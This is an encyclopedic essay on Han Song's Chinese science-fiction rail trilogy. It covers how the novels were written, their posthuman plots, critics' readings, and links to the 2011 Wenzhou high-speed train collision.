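# Han Song's rail trilogy: Subway, High-Speed Rail and Track

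## What are the three books, and how did they come to be written?

The rail trilogy consists of three science fiction novels by the Chinese writer Han Song, published between 2010 and 2013: *Subway* (*Ditie*, 地铁), *High-Speed Rail* (*Gaotie*, 高铁) and *Track* (*Guidao*, 轨道). Each centres on a rail system that its passengers do not understand, and many of them stop being human. Critics call these creatures posthuman, meaning that they descend from people or were made from them but no longer count as people. The books are bleak and crowded, with some black humour. Aloisio warns in *Han Song*, a French study of the author, that ordinary readers may find some of his work hard to decipher. The third novel is also called *Tracks* or *Orbits* in English. Zichen, a former colleague of Han's, uses *Orbits* in *Han Song*, an introduction to the writer, and calls the set the "Rails trilogy".

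Han (b. 1965) comes from Chongqing and studied English and journalism at Wuhan University. He is a senior editor at Xinhua, the state news agency. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Han Song* entry, his standing as a journalist lets him shrug off the fact that many of his books soon vanish from Chinese shops. Huang (2025) reports in *「幻境」與「科幻境」*, a long study of *Subway* and the Chinese ghost story, that he writes fiction before and after work and at four or five in the morning.

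Han's journalism and fiction influence each other. In March 2011 he told Chitralekha Basu of the newspaper *China Daily* that a journalist in China already lives in a science fiction world. In a 2010 essay he had written that "China's reality has now become more science fictional than science fiction", as translated in Mingwei Song's (2023) review of Han's later novel *Hospital*.

Song, a literary scholar at Wellesley College, also named the movement to which Han belongs. He borrowed the term "new wave" from the history of British and American science fiction to describe the experimental and often dark science fiction that Chinese authors have written since about 1989. In *再現「不可見」之物* (2016), an essay on how the new wave represents "invisible" things, Song identifies Liu Cixin and Han as its leading writers. Liu, who wrote *The Three-Body Problem*, changes a law of physics and works out the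 consequences, while Han starts from an ordinary day in China and reveals something inexplicable beneath it.

### Four stories and a fifth part

Han wrote *Subway* by rewriting four separate stories he had already published and adding a new ending. Huang describes this history, and Dark Moon Books' *A Bibliography of English Language Fiction for Han Song* lists the magazine issues in which the stories appeared.

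| Part of *Subway* | Earlier story | First printing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Last Train" (末班) | "Last Subway" | the collection *Gravestone of the Universe*, 1997 or 1998 |
| 2. "Alarm" (惊变) | "Subway Alarm" | *Science Fiction World*, September 2003 |
| 3. "Symbols" (符号) | "Symbol World" | *Science Fiction Illustrated*, July 2005 |
| 4. "Heaven" (天堂) | "No Subway in Heaven" | *Science Fiction World*, July 2005 |
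| 5. "Ruins" (废墟) | none | new in the book |

Huang dates the collection containing "Last Subway" to 1997, while the SF Encyclopedia and Dark Moon Books give 1998. The story may well be older. Basu reports that the collection waited ten years because publishers found its despair "too dark". The whole volume cannot have waited that long, since its title story first appeared in 1991, but even a shorter delay would mean "Last Subway" was written earlier than the publication date suggests.

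Some of the imagery goes back further. In 1999 Han published a novel about UFOs, *Let's Go Look for Aliens*, most of which he had written in 1994 and 1995. It opens with a subway collision. As the crowd runs, the hero sees a faceless dwarf walking the other way with a large glass bottle on his shoulder. Similar dwarfs and bottles appear in the first part of *Subway*. The image predates the finished book by about fifteen years.

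Sources disagree on whether *Subway* was published in 2010 or 2011. The SF Encyclopedia and Song's later review give 2010, while Huang, Dark Moon Books and Song's 2016 essay give 2011. Those that name a publisher all give Shanghai People's Publishing House, and none mentions a second edition. Han's preface refers to the opening of Chengdu's first subway line in 2010, so he was still working on the book that year. By mid-March 2011, Basu had described it as Han's latest book and dated it to 2010. Most likely there was a single edition, which reached readers around the turn of the year. Huang and Song's 2016 essay both cite the book by page number, so the year they give, 2011, is probably the one printed in it.

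Han kept revising the stories after magazines had published them. In "Symbols", a character quotes a tale by the Japanese writer Kajio Shinji about beings who live unnoticed among humans. Huang found that the quotation is missing from the 2005 magazine version. It matches a Chinese translation that *Science Fiction World* published in February 2007, so Han was revising "Symbols" in 2007 or later, when he was already working on the other two novels.

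A larger change was the addition of ghosts. Zhiguai (志怪), "records of the strange", are short classical Chinese tales of ghosts, shape-changers and hidden worlds. In one, two men get lost in the mountains, return home to find nobody they know, and eventually trace a seventh-generation descendant. In another, a man stops to watch boys play a board game, and when he gets up, his axe handle has rotted away. The most famous collection in this tradition is Pu Songling's *Liaozhai zhiyi* (*Strange Tales from a Chinese Studio*), which is full of fox spirits and tender female ghosts. Han read it as a small boy and fell in love with one of the ghosts.

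Han returned to this material as a reporter. In 2001 he and a Xinhua colleague, Li Ziliang, published a book about a haunted slope in Yunnan province, where local people hear an army marching after dark. They interviewed witnesses, questioned the national earthquake bureau and searched old books. They favoured the explanation that silicon and magnetic ore in the local rock had recorded an ancient battle and were playing it back. Back in Beijing, Han read *Liaozhai* daily, along with many other ghost collections. Huang sees this as the turning point between the 1990s story "Last Subway", which begins on an ordinary moonlit night, and the novel *Subway*, which has tombs and spectres from the start.

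That seems right about the book's tone, but it doesn't fully explain where Han's strangeness came from. The faceless dwarf with his bottle had appeared years before the trip to Yunnan, and in an essay collection of 2000 Han was already praising *Liaozhai* as the greatest work of fantasy. On the cover, the publisher promised both a Kafka in an electronic cage and a *Liaozhai* for the age of technology. *Liaozhai* seems the stronger influence, since Han told Chiara Cigarini in a 2018 interview for *Chinese Literature Today* that before writing *Subway* he had read nothing by Kafka except "The Metamorphosis".

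In the same interview, Han said that he writes very fast and takes his words straight from the subconscious. The critic Jia Liyuan, whom Huang quotes, finds the characters wooden, compares the adjectives to a flood of muddy water, and blames haste. Huang argues that some of this comes from older literary conventions rather than carelessness, since the strings of four-character phrases in "Ruins" follow the paired phrasing of classical landscape writing, and characters are introduced with set-piece portraits like those in premodern fiction. This explains the style, but readers may still find two hundred pages of it tiring.

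### The other two novels

New Star Press published *High-Speed Rail* in 2012, and Shanghai Science Popularization Press published *Track* in 2013. Although *Track* came out last, Han had a first draft by about 2007, according to Huang, some three years before *Subway* came out as a book. Huang dates the writing of *High-Speed Rail* to between about 2007 and 2010. It was largely complete before the fatal train collision near Wenzhou in July 2011, which Han discusses in the book's afterword.

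This helps to explain why the novels share so much, including an odd set of signs that appears in all three. The letter C, which in *Subway* belongs to a cola-like drink sold everywhere, appears in *High-Speed Rail* on the back of a head and on the train police's armbands. *Track* repeats *Subway*'s explanation of the name S City, a future Shanghai whose S stands for submit, sustain, survive and succumb. Because Han was working on all three manuscripts at roughly the same time, it makes more sense to see these repetitions as drawn from one stock of material than as references to an earlier volume.

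### Why trains

Han's account begins with his first subway ride, which frightened him. He told Cigarini that the subway struck him as a very strange kind of transport that suddenly seemed to carry the whole Chinese people in a single carriage. He also noticed how many ways there were underground to destroy a person's humanity.

Han developed this into an argument in his preface to *Subway*. The preface's title translates as "The Subway Carnival of the Chinese". He writes that the nation that built the Great Wall has now laid a rail network that ranks among the world's first in speed, length, density and altitude. (The wall's Chinese name includes the length ten thousand *li*, or 5,000 kilometres, and Han puts the railways at more than that.) He says the subway has become a focus for the feelings, desires, values and fate of the Chinese, and that people see it as the mark of a civilized city.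 When Chengdu got its first line, editors there quoted Ezra Pound's poem about faces in a Paris metro station and looked forward to the shopping streets changing like a chrysalis into a butterfly. Han reused the butterfly in "Symbols", in a much less pleasant form.

The preface becomes darker when Han writes about himself. Sitting in what he calls a closed iron box made by Westerners, he tries to imagine China in 1863, the year London opened the first underground railway. For him, writing about more than a century of Chinese railways means writing about nearly two centuries of modernization. He suspects that the passengers around him have no such thoughts, and this leaves him afraid and lonely. He described the subway to Basu as a false shelter that carries people who stand face to face but never know each other toward "an unknowable, uncontrollable future".

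The idea of shelter has a basis in fact. Beijing's subway, the country's first, opened in 1969, and Song points out that its planners originally intended it as a refuge from nuclear war. Subways, and later high-speed and magnetic levitation trains, came to stand for rapid growth only after the economic reforms that began in the late 1970s. Song adds that Beijing's first line was a loop on which a train could in theory run forever, like the endless journeys in the novel, but he seems to have confused two lines. The 1969 line ran from the main railway station to the western suburbs. The ring, today's Line 2, came later, though still long before Han published "Last Subway".

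A preface like this encourages readers to see the work as national allegory, the American critic Fredric Jameson's term for a story whose private events stand for the situation of a whole nation. Critics also write of alienation, which means becoming a stranger to oneself, one's work or other people. Ren Yijiang treats alienation by technology as a main concern of *Subway*. The Chinese word, *yihua* (异化), literally means turning into something different, so it already covers commuters growing wings or shrinking into apes, which an English novelist would have to invent as a metaphor for alienation. Han made the connection himself when he told Basu that science, technology and modernization were alien to Chinese culture: "If we buy into them, we turn ourselves into monsters". This is a very sweeping claim about Chinese culture, but it describes what happens to his passengers almost exactly.

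### What exists in English

Paper Republic's *Han Song 韩松* page, part of a database of Chinese writing in translation, lists none of the rail novels in English. The only books by Han it lists in English are the three volumes of his later *Hospital* trilogy, all translated by Michael Berry. According to Dark Moon Books, two of the stories behind *Subway* have been translated into English. Joel Martinsen translated "The Last Subway" for the magazine *Pathlight* in 2012, and an anthology of the same name reprinted it in 2015. Nathaniel Isaacson's translation of "Subway Alarm" appeared in *A Primer to Han Song* in 2020 as "Transformation Subway". Paper Republic's *地铁惊变 (lit. Subway Alarm)* entry also lists an excerpt from that story translated by Rachel Faith.

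"Subway Alarm" is probably a more reliable guide to the novel than "Last Subway". Huang compared passages of the 2003 text of "Subway Alarm" with the book and found no differences, whereas Han heavily reworked "Last Subway". Dark Moon Books lists no English version of "Symbol World" or "No Subway in Heaven".

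## What happens to the passengers in Subway?

Each of the five parts of *Subway* is set further in the future than the last, with an almost completely new cast. The only family tie Huang mentions is that a man in the second part is the son-in-law of the clerk in the first. But, as Fontaine Lien (2024) notes in *Ongoing Apocalypse and Ecological Consciousness in Han Song’s Science Fiction*, the trains keep running through several ends of the world, and Han never explains why.

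### The clerk and the bottles

"Last Train" is about Lao Wang, an ageing clerk who spends his nights filling in forms. He keeps checking his watch, although after years of night shifts he hardly needs to. The forms thrill and terrify him. He pictures them as a maze where a single wrong entry could bring down the office building, then the city and then the world. He considers this worse than nuclear war, a prospect he found exciting when he took part in an air-raid drill as a young man. In a passage that Lien translates, people of his generation expect the survivors of a nuclear war to "gloriously transform through radiation, becoming a different kind of being". The passengers eventually transform without a war.

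One night Lao Wang takes the last train home, while a corpse-blue Coca-Cola sign over the city blots out the moonlight. An hour passes without the train reaching his station, and his watch stops. Everyone else in the carriage looks asleep or dead. When he tries to wake the passenger opposite, his hand goes straight through the body. Then faceless figures the size of ten-year-olds appear, wearing grey overalls. They carry the passengers out and put each one in a large glass bottle of green liquid.

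Lao Wang escapes alone. He tries to warn people, but nobody believes him, as he half expected. The daytime belongs to the young, who dismiss whatever an old man says as talking in his sleep. His own enquiries lead nowhere. He also returns a lost identity document to its owner, a young Mr Wu, and watches enviously as Wu disappears into the crowd.

Lao Wang ends up in a bottle too. Ren quotes Han's description of him curled up naked, his hands and feet shrunk like a laboratory frog's. Huang quotes lines in which he looks thoroughly satisfied, like a child asleep in the womb. Han called this chapter "Foetus or Specimen", and the description fits either word. His satisfaction is more disturbing than his shrunken body, because it means that the porters hardly need to use force. Ni Fan (2020), in an article on the mood of the *Subway* stories, sees this kind of numbness throughout them, with characters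 so emotionally dulled that they scarcely notice what happens to their bodies.

### The train that will not stop

In "Alarm", the son-in-law, Zhou Xing, gets on a crowded train that doesn't stop. A woman growls that they have run into a ghost, and her face reminds him of the fox spirits in *Liaozhai*. He wonders whether the earlier journeys were the unreal ones, practice runs in a simulator where a machine supplied stations every few minutes to keep everybody calm.

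Then the passengers begin to age. Zhou Xing wonders whether a minute now lasts an hour, a month or a year, and what law of physics could make time run faster. The old people around him look like waste that time has digested, on its way to a secret incinerator.

Only one passenger does anything practical. Xiaoji, a rock climber, breaks a window and sets out to see what is happening in the rest of the train. He finds that the carriages have become separate worlds:

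- In one, people have developed a new script. It resembles Tangut, the writing of a medieval kingdom in north-western China, and Xiaoji can't read a single character.
- In another, a hundred passengers have arranged themselves in concentric circles.
- Some passengers imitate the roots of a thousand-year-old tree.
- Others build houses out of human bones.
- Some carriages swarm with life, and others are completely silent.

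The passengers' societies diverge much as biologists say new species form on islands, where a small group loses contact with its neighbours and its descendants grow different over time. In Subway, locked carriages separate the groups, and time passes quickly. But Han leaves out natural selection, or at least doesn't show what the passengers in each carriage are adapting to. They all came from the same crowd on the same evening, and their surroundings were identical, so the differences between their societies look arbitrary.

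The passengers in Xiaoji's own carriage put their faith in technology. One of them, a scientist, has a "portable energy converter", which is supposed to maintain everyone's strength and metabolism. People who have never cared about science all put on interested faces. The converter's tattered manual turns out to be a copy of *Dushu* (*Reading*), a real Beijing journal of books and ideas that recurs in the novel in unlikely roles. The passengers survive, but as naked apes, bony and weak, with thin cherry-coloured skin and barely recognizable faces.

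Huang sees the apes as Han's warning about technology, and the scene certainly mocks people who trust a gadget because they have nothing else. But blaming only the converter is too simple, because the people in the carriage with the bone houses behave little better, and by the end of the journey the passengers in every carriage have lost their human form. If anything, the converter seems to work, since it keeps the passengers alive, even though they don't remain human.

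Xiaoji reaches the front of the train. He excitedly tells a policeman that they are travelling through a curved tunnel full of stars, towards the glow of newborn galaxies. Ren takes him as an example of the young, who adore progress whatever it does to them, and contrasts him with the frightened Lao Wang. The two men do differ in this way, but Zhou Xing is also young, and he is miserable. Even Xiaoji gets depressed on the way, when he catches himself thinking about old ghost stories that he never believed. He decides that he is still an ordinary man and probably not qualified to enter one of the new carriages and begin another kind of life.

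After several light years the train reaches a station, where the passengers pour out as ants, worms, fish, trees and grass and head for their transfer exits. The joke is that they are no longer human but still have to change trains. According to Song, even the arrival is unreal, because the platform is an illusion produced by an indescribable brain.

### Xiaowu, Kaka and Frederick Taylor

"Symbols" takes place about half a century later in S City. It opens with a man named Xiaowu running through the streets while things fly at him, including bee-sized cameras that feed data to a market research company's supercomputer. Industrial dye has turned the acid rain dark red, and the rain counts as the city's most fashionable form of art. Oil is scarce, so drivers keep a coal stove burning on the back seat. Rich people wear artificial gills in their cheeks to filter the air. Xiaowu has lost his memory,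 and Song connects him with the hero of Jia Zhangke's 1998 film *Xiao Wu*, who is lost in his own home town.

People in S City expect a disaster, and everyone with the means is trying to leave. The citizens of "M country", plainly the United States, are building a spaceship, and those of "J country", Japan, have reportedly moved to Proxima Centauri already. S City's own experiment, meant to compete with the American ship, fails. The company behind the C drink is involved in much of this. An aircraft it had financed crashed five years earlier. Its drink now comes in the form of trees, tubes, spirals and smoke. An American explains that the four C-words behind the name (control, contain, calculate and circle) pair up with the S of S City to form a double helix, like DNA.

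Underground, Xiaowu finds a well with the dried bodies of young women curled around it. He climbs in, loses his sense of time, and can't find the place again the next day. He then meets Kaka, a brave and clever young woman who may not be alive. Xiaowu wonders whether the answer she is looking for could save her and the people who died on her plane. She reminds him of the ghosts in *Liaozhai* who warm a shy student's bed at night and turn into skeletons at dawn. The searchers also include a journalist, a farmer, a scholar and a foreign businessman.

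They want to know where the missing passengers went. A thick growth of something like a fungus, the "Friend of the Subway", covers the tunnel walls and lives off decaying uranium in the rock. Creatures with transparent wings and the bodies of geckos move through it, each with a machine box on one side of its head and a red bar code on its thigh or buttock. These creatures are the missing passengers. They haul the fungus around and mine a substance called Innis, the raw material for a subway network across the universe. Its name comes from the economist Harold Innis, who wrote a history of the Canadian Pacific Railway before he turned to studying communications.

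The searchers also start to change, and one of the changed men, a foreigner, confesses that he is really Frederick Winslow Taylor, born in M country in the middle of the nineteenth century. The historical Taylor (1856–1915) was the American engineer who founded "scientific management". He complained that everyone could see forests disappearing, but wasted human movement left nothing to see. His remedy was to break a job into motions, time them and prescribe how long each should take. He published *The Principles of Scientific Management* in 1911.

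Han's Taylor, whose own system has now turned him into a winged gecko, tells the story as a creation myth. Before the American Civil War, he says, the world moved at the speed of wind, water, animals and people. Then James Watt came down like a god with his steam engine. In Taylor's telling, matter and energy fell in love with speed, and ordinary people could no longer keep up, so in 1911 he designed a watertight "system" that standardized time and space. The chronology is loose, since Watt's engine was nearly a century old when the Civil War began, but this is the most direct explanation of the tunnels that anyone in the novel offers. In this account, people made the machines fast, found themselves too slow for them, and brought in an expert, Taylor, to redesign the people.

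Kaka changes the most. She becomes a hybrid of human, butterfly and gecko, and shines with a metallic light, while the others stink. Xiaowu dashes her to pieces, then carries her remains through the tunnels like a man going to bury his wife, thinking fondly of everything that people used to call love. He feels his brain bend into the letter C. As he dies, he begs the children to save him, but the only answer is the jeering of babies. His plea reverses the last line of Lu Xun's "Diary of a Madman", which asks the reader to save the children.

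### Heaven and the ruins

By the time of "Heaven", a single enormous train is still running, and tribes of posthumans live in the tunnels around it. Its eighteenth captain, Wuwang, has no eyes. He does not know where to lead his people and has little interest in the question, but he has heard of a "previous world" called Heaven and sets off for it with his companion Chengzi.

On the way he passes through something like a museum of human history. The Dragon tribe belongs to the age of myth. The Flame tribe are made of clay and know how to use fire. The Wheel tribe drive a motor vehicle and use *Dushu* as its operating manual. The last group is the "Derrida Autonomous Body", a society of glowing women with a seven-member management team. The women kill their baby boys and keep the lowest-ranking women as lamps. In the 2005 magazine version, Han named this society after another French philosopher,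 Louis Althusser, and Huang found the episode otherwise identical.

The surface is no refuge. Song says that evolved rats have already taken over the human ruins there. Ren describes Wuwang's meeting with the "people of Heaven", who are tall, golden-skinned and dressed in spotless white. They smile with slight embarrassment and don't answer his questions. He feels like a skinned rat and is too ashamed to look at them, although he has no eyes. Neither critic explains how these people are related to the rats.

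"Ruins" jumps forward five centuries. Humanity's descendants, who live on an asteroid, send a boy and a girl, Wushui and Luzhu, to find out why civilization fell. Earth is now a tourist attraction called the Ruins Park. Its guards are a horse-faced man and an ox-headed robot, modelled on the two jailers of the traditional Chinese hell. In the snow, the visitors find whole families sitting upright in their homes, dead and smiling. Wushui faints and wakes beside some ratlike animals and an elegant blond man in white leather who looks like his father. Luzhu dies speaking of learning to love, and the keeper of the ruins whispers to Wushui that "this is love". In his final moment, Wushui discovers that nothing exists.

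### Clocks that stall, race and run in place

Huang finds three distortions of time in the novel. Time stalls on Lao Wang's train and races on Zhou Xing's. The third distortion, in "Symbols", is harder to describe, and Kaka illustrates it with an old story about travellers going up the Yangtze gorges by boat. They would sail for three days and nights and still see Yellow Ox Mountain ahead, because the river winds and the peak is so high. The story comes from Li Daoyuan's sixth-century geography, *Commentary on the Water Classic*. Xiaowu doubts that this could happen in a subway, but he doesn't know what to answer when Kaka asks what would happen if the train never stopped.

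The search party finds the answer on foot. They pass a series of stations with names from the foreign settlements of old Shanghai, including one named after the missionary Robert Morrison. They end at what looks like the platform where they began, now in ruins. They have travelled a long way and into the future, but they are back where they started. Taylor quotes the same saying about Yellow Ox Mountain to describe the slow world that his system abolished, yet the fastest transport ever built has brought back the unchanging view.

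Huang argues that Han scrambles time to resist the industrial clock, and there is some support for this. Railways helped to create standard time, because trains in different towns had to run to one timetable. Han's commuters march in step like machines from a factory, and don't need to consult the timetable because they follow it by muscle memory. Kaka and Xiaowu's conversation ends with the thought that it might be better to go back to ancient times. Han clearly dislikes the timetable, but he doesn't seem to believe that life without it would be kinder. The passengers get no relief when the clock fails. Lao Wang's troubles begin when his watch stops, and fast time kills people on Zhou Xing's train.

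### Evolution without progress

The apes, geckos and worms suggest evolution in reverse. In "Evolution or Samsara?", a 2018 article that Huang quotes, the critic Wang Yao finds repetition and cyclical return in Han's fiction as early as a 1987 story. Samsara is the Buddhist cycle of birth, death and rebirth. According to Wang, Han doesn't imagine history as evolving towards a goal, and he uses his mazes and reappearing wastelands to expose the modern belief in progress as absurd and uncertain.

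"Heaven" fits this account best. Wuwang feels that each tunnel he passes through is another birth, and the tribes take him from myth to fire to the wheel but no nearer to a destination. Lien also uses the idea of samsara, which she describes as endless wandering, and observes that death in the novel keeps leading to mutation and new ways of living. The comparison is limited, because in Buddhism a person's conduct shapes the next life and people can escape the cycle. Han's passengers did nothing to deserve becoming grass, and none of them escapes.

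Huang compares Han with Liu Cixin. In Liu's story "The Micro-Era" (1999), the sun burns the Earth and humanity survives by shrinking to the size of microbes. The tiny people are cheerful, and shrinking solves the problem as intended. Han's passengers also shrink and wither, but nobody can identify the problem.

### An unsolved case

Critics explain the events differently. According to Lien, beings from the future, who may or may not be mutated humans, have made experimental wormholes to avoid the end of the world, and the wormholes cause the passengers to mutate. Song connects the disasters with "cosmicization", a sort of globalization on the scale of the universe, and with an experiment that the government appears to be running but that belongs to a company operating on several planets. Both accounts could be true. But neither explains the purpose of keeping a clerk in a bottle, and both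 seem doubtful given that one platform is imaginary and nothing exists on the last page.

Song concludes that Han never solves the mystery, and Lien agrees, despite her wormhole interpretation. She thinks this is the book's strength. Most stories about the end of the world comfort their readers, either because somebody survives or because the end makes sense. Liu's *Three-Body* trilogy kills off nearly all of humanity and then destroys the universe, but it still gives readers a satisfying conclusion. *Subway* doesn't, so they remain uneasy.

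This argument is convincing for "Alarm". There the reader knows what is wrong: the train won't stop, time is speeding up, and the carriages are growing apart. Only the cause is unexplained, which is frightening. The argument is less convincing for the last three parts, where, as Song says, Han sometimes abandons a connected story for bursts of sensation. Readers who can't tell what has happened are less likely to be haunted by why it happened.

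## What do High-Speed Rail and Track add?

*High-Speed Rail* is set on a newer and more prestigious kind of train than *Subway*. China's first high-speed trains entered regular service in April 2007, around the time Han began the book. By 2011 the country had the longest high-speed network in the world.

In *China Dreams*, a survey of Chinese science fiction for the magazine *Clarkesworld*, the American writer Ken Liu describes the novel as a series of surreal, dark and violent images. He takes the rail network as a metaphor for the "devolution (or perhaps unmooring) of values" in China. Devolution implies that people's values used to be better, while unmooring means only that people have lost whatever held them in place.

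Aloisio quotes remarks by Han that support each view. In 2005 Han said that science fiction let him explore how deceit, baseness and vice evolve among the Chinese in a technological civilization, which sounds like decline. But at the end of 2012, the year the novel came out, he told an interviewer that human beings had never lost their innate malice, that technology had only repressed it, and that a spark of chaos would bring out the worst in Chinese and Westerners alike. If the second remark is right, there was no better state to decline from, and "unmooring" is the more accurate word.

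### A train from five countries

In the afterword, "Moving Forward in Bewilderment", Han describes the high-speed train as a hotchpotch of Japanese, German, Swedish and French technology with some Chinese inventions added. He finds this baffling and asks what sort of thing the train is, who its passengers are, and whether they might be *yixing* (異形), creatures of alien shape. *Yixing* is also the Chinese title of Ridley Scott's film *Alien*.

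The description of the train is fair. The railways ministry had bought designs from Kawasaki, Siemens, Alstom and Bombardier (whose model for China derived from a Swedish train), and Chinese factories built and adapted them. The step from the train's origins to its passengers' identity is much stranger. Spain also runs trains of German design, and people don't think this makes Spaniards less Spanish. Han seems to think of the train as a body that the passengers share, so that not knowing where it came from means not knowing what they are. Huang connects the passage with a "loss of the sense of identity" that Han attributes to the boom in transport technology.

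This is weak as an argument, but Han may not have meant it as one. He told Cigarini that Chinese science fiction deals with everyday troubles such as pollution, food and corruption, and that the particular case matters less than a "feeling". Here it is the feeling of sitting in a train that one's country is proud of and being unsure whose train it is.

Foreigners could be just as unsure of themselves when they looked at China. In *站在新起點上的「中托邦」* (2022), an essay on China as a "Sino-topia", Han recalls a dinner in Beijing in January 2011 with the Australian scholar Mark Harrison. Harrison said Westerners look at China partly as a mirror for finding their own identity. When another guest asked whether Australians considered themselves Westerners, Harrison joked that they considered themselves Chinese, because the whole world would become one China.

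### The Wenzhou collision

Six months after that dinner, on the evening of 23 July 2011, one high-speed train ran into the back of another on a viaduct near Wenzhou, in Zhejiang province. Carriages fell to the ground. The collision killed 40 people and injured 172.

Lightning blew a fuse in the signalling equipment at Wenzhou South station. The equipment kept using its last reading from before the fault, which showed an empty section of track, so the signal stayed green. Lightning also disrupted the track circuits, which detect trains and send them instructions, and the faulty codes triggered the automatic brakes of train D3115. Its driver needed more than seven minutes to get it moving again. Meanwhile, controllers had allowed train D301 to leave the previous station, and it entered the same section.

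In December 2011 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the findings of its investigation. The investigators blamed serious flaws in the design of the signalling equipment, lax checks before it went into use, and a poor response after the lightning strike. They held 54 people responsible, including the former railways minister Liu Zhijun, whom the government had removed in February over a corruption case.

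Han writes in the afterword that the accident can be seen as an alarm bell for a country modernizing in a great hurry. Many people in China said much the same that summer. In a message that spread widely online, the commentator Tong Dahuan begged China to slow down and wait for its people and its soul.

The comparison needs some care, because the trains were not going very fast. D301 was travelling at 99 kilometres an hour when it hit D3115, which was barely moving. The mixture of foreign technologies does not explain much either. D3115 was a Swedish-derived train and D301 a Japanese-derived one, but the equipment that failed was a Chinese signalling system. The official findings do support Han about the speed of construction. Officials hurried the building of the network, the railways put the signalling system into service without checking it properly, and passengers died as a result.

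In the 2022 essay, Han puts the accident in a different context. He lists it among the events that made 2011 feel like the eve of a turning point, along with the earthquake in Japan and the deaths of Osama bin Laden, Muammar Gaddafi and Kim Jong-il. He treats it there as one of several shocks to the world and draws no particular lesson about trains.

### Did the crash inspire the novel?

Han often starts from the news. In 2002, a China Airlines jet crashed on its way from Taipei to Hong Kong. Many of the passengers had been taking a roundabout route to the mainland. Han then wrote "Taiwan Drift", a story in which the strait between Taiwan and the mainland slowly narrows to two metres. Aloisio gives two more examples. "Resurrection Bricks" takes its title from bricks that an architect made from the rubble of the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, and "Security Check" came from tighter controls at Beijing's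 subway entrances.

The arrival of high-speed trains in 2007 is a likelier starting point for *High-Speed Rail* than the collision, which happened after Han had largely finished the book. He could still have changed individual passages in the months before publication, and the afterword certainly responds to the accident.

Han had already connected crashes with economic growth in *Let's Go Look for Aliens*, his 1999 novel that opens with a subway collision. A reporter named Chen Yu looks into the background to the disaster and finds that more migrants have arrived, the city is crowded, and the subway has added trains to make money. He calls the rising number of traffic accidents a discordant note in a time of rapid growth. The Chinese phrase literally means "not harmonious". By coincidence, both trains in the Wenzhou crash belonged to a series named Harmony, which did not yet exist when Han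 wrote the book.

Such coincidences have earned Han a reputation for prophecy. Aloisio notes that Han's novel *Mars Shines on America*, first published in 2000, attracted attention in the United States because its hero witnesses the collapse of the World Trade Center. The coincidence involving *High-Speed Rail* has a simpler explanation. Han had believed since the 1990s that a country building so fast would have accidents, and an accident did later happen.

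### Track and the countdown in S City

The Chinese title of the third novel, *Guidao*, can mean a railway track or the orbit of a planet. The first meaning has a political history. Huang cites the critic Carlos Rojas, who points out that during the reforms of the 1980s China used slogans about marching towards the world and running on the same track as it. The track in these slogans is one that others have already laid.

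*Track* follows a large cast through many places in S City as the city counts down to the end of the world. *Subway* explains the city's name about a third of the way through, but *Track* does so on page 4, so its readers know almost from the start that the city is named for submission and survival. The countdown also sets a date for the approaching disaster, which in *Subway* was a rumour that people tried not to discuss. When Han drafted the book, around 2007, Beijing was publicly counting down to the 2008 Olympics and Shanghai to its 2010 World Expo. The novel may be a parody of these displays, or Han may simply have wanted a way to mark time in the story.

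Besides Shanghai, Song suggests another source for the letter S: the "S-town" that stands for the whole of China in the work of Lu Xun, the founding figure of modern Chinese fiction. The two explanations are compatible. At the dinner in 2011, Harrison had just come from Shanghai and told Han that Pudong, the district of new towers east of the river, was entirely a city of the future, while the older west bank represented the present. Shanghai would have been an obvious choice for a writer who wanted a single place to stand for the country's future.

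Han names some chapters after Chinese myths, including one called "Nüwa or Jingwei". Nüwa is the goddess who made people out of clay and mended the broken sky with melted stones. Jingwei was a girl who drowned in the Eastern Sea and became a bird, and she has been dropping twigs and pebbles into the water ever since to fill it up. The names are easy to confuse because the girl was also called Nüwa before her death, written with a different second character. The "or" matters for a city waiting for catastrophe because the goddess repairs the damage, while the bird will never finish her work. Jingwei also suits the trilogy because she is a human who turned into an animal.

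Chapter 24 is called "Kunlun Mountain", after the peak that joins heaven and earth in Chinese myth. In the passage Huang quotes, a first-person narrator wakes and crawls out of wreckage and corpses. As if his soul had left his body, he dimly sees Kunlun at the centre of the universe, surrounded by countless flashing galaxies. Here *guidao* seems to have its other meaning, "orbit". The traditional Kunlun is home to the Queen Mother of the West, who can grant immortality, but Han's mountain is freezing and snow-covered, with no birds or animals.

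Huang thinks *Subway* had already begun this use of ancient material in a story about the future. The myths are much older than most of the ghosts in *Subway*, and they concern whole worlds, while *Liaozhai* usually concerns one unlucky scholar. But Han had drafted *Track* before he finished *Subway*, so the turn to myth was not a late change of direction.

### Dr Li's theory of railways

*Track* also contains a treatise by a Dr Li Shuikuan, who argues that all the problems of rail transport are a single aesthetic problem. He says that aesthetic problems are problems of literature and art, and that these are military problems. In his view, countries have different ideas about art, so the souls inside their people's bodies differ too.

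Huang quotes the passage approvingly as a statement of how technology, art and society are connected, but it reads more like a joke. The treatise shares its title, *The Path of Beauty*, with a famous history of Chinese art and taste that the philosopher Li Zehou published in 1981. The two characters of Zehou mean roughly "marsh" and "thick", and those of Shuikuan mean "water" and "wide". Shuikuan, a crank with a theory of trains, is apparently Han's parody of Li, who was one of the most admired Chinese thinkers of the 1980s.

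The theory's last step is less absurd in China than it would be elsewhere. In his 1942 talks on literature and art at Yan'an, which set Communist cultural policy for decades, Mao Zedong said that the revolution needed a cultural army as well as one with guns. Dr Li goes further and treats art as entirely a military matter.

His remark about souls also bears on the question Han asks in the afterword to *High-Speed Rail*. If a nation's character lies in its art, it doesn't matter how many countries helped to design the train, and the passengers can stop worrying about who they are. Han has this comforting answer come from a man who is hard to take seriously.

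The treatise may not be part of the story. Huang presents it as part of the novel, but a footnote attributes the quotation to Han's afterword, on page 124. Chapter 24 is on page 244, so either the page number or the attribution must be wrong. A fictional expert with a parodic name is more likely to appear in the story than in an afterword.

Han called that afterword "Facing Disillusionment". The Chinese verb, *zhimian*, means to look straight at something. It would probably remind readers who went to school in China of Lu Xun's 1926 essay in memory of a student whom government guards had shot. In it, Lu Xun writes that a true warrior dares to look straight at a bleak life.

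### A magazine, a letter and a trilogy

Dr Li's treatise has a counterpart in the magazine *Dushu*, which characters in *Subway* keep misidentifying. One thinks it is a guide to escaping from the subway, and others think it is the house journal of the company that makes the C drink. A farmer finds an old copy and tears out half of it to use as toilet paper. Han mentions the magazine again in both later novels. Its publisher revived it in 1979, after nearly two decades, and it became a favourite of the intellectuals who were also reading Li Zehou.

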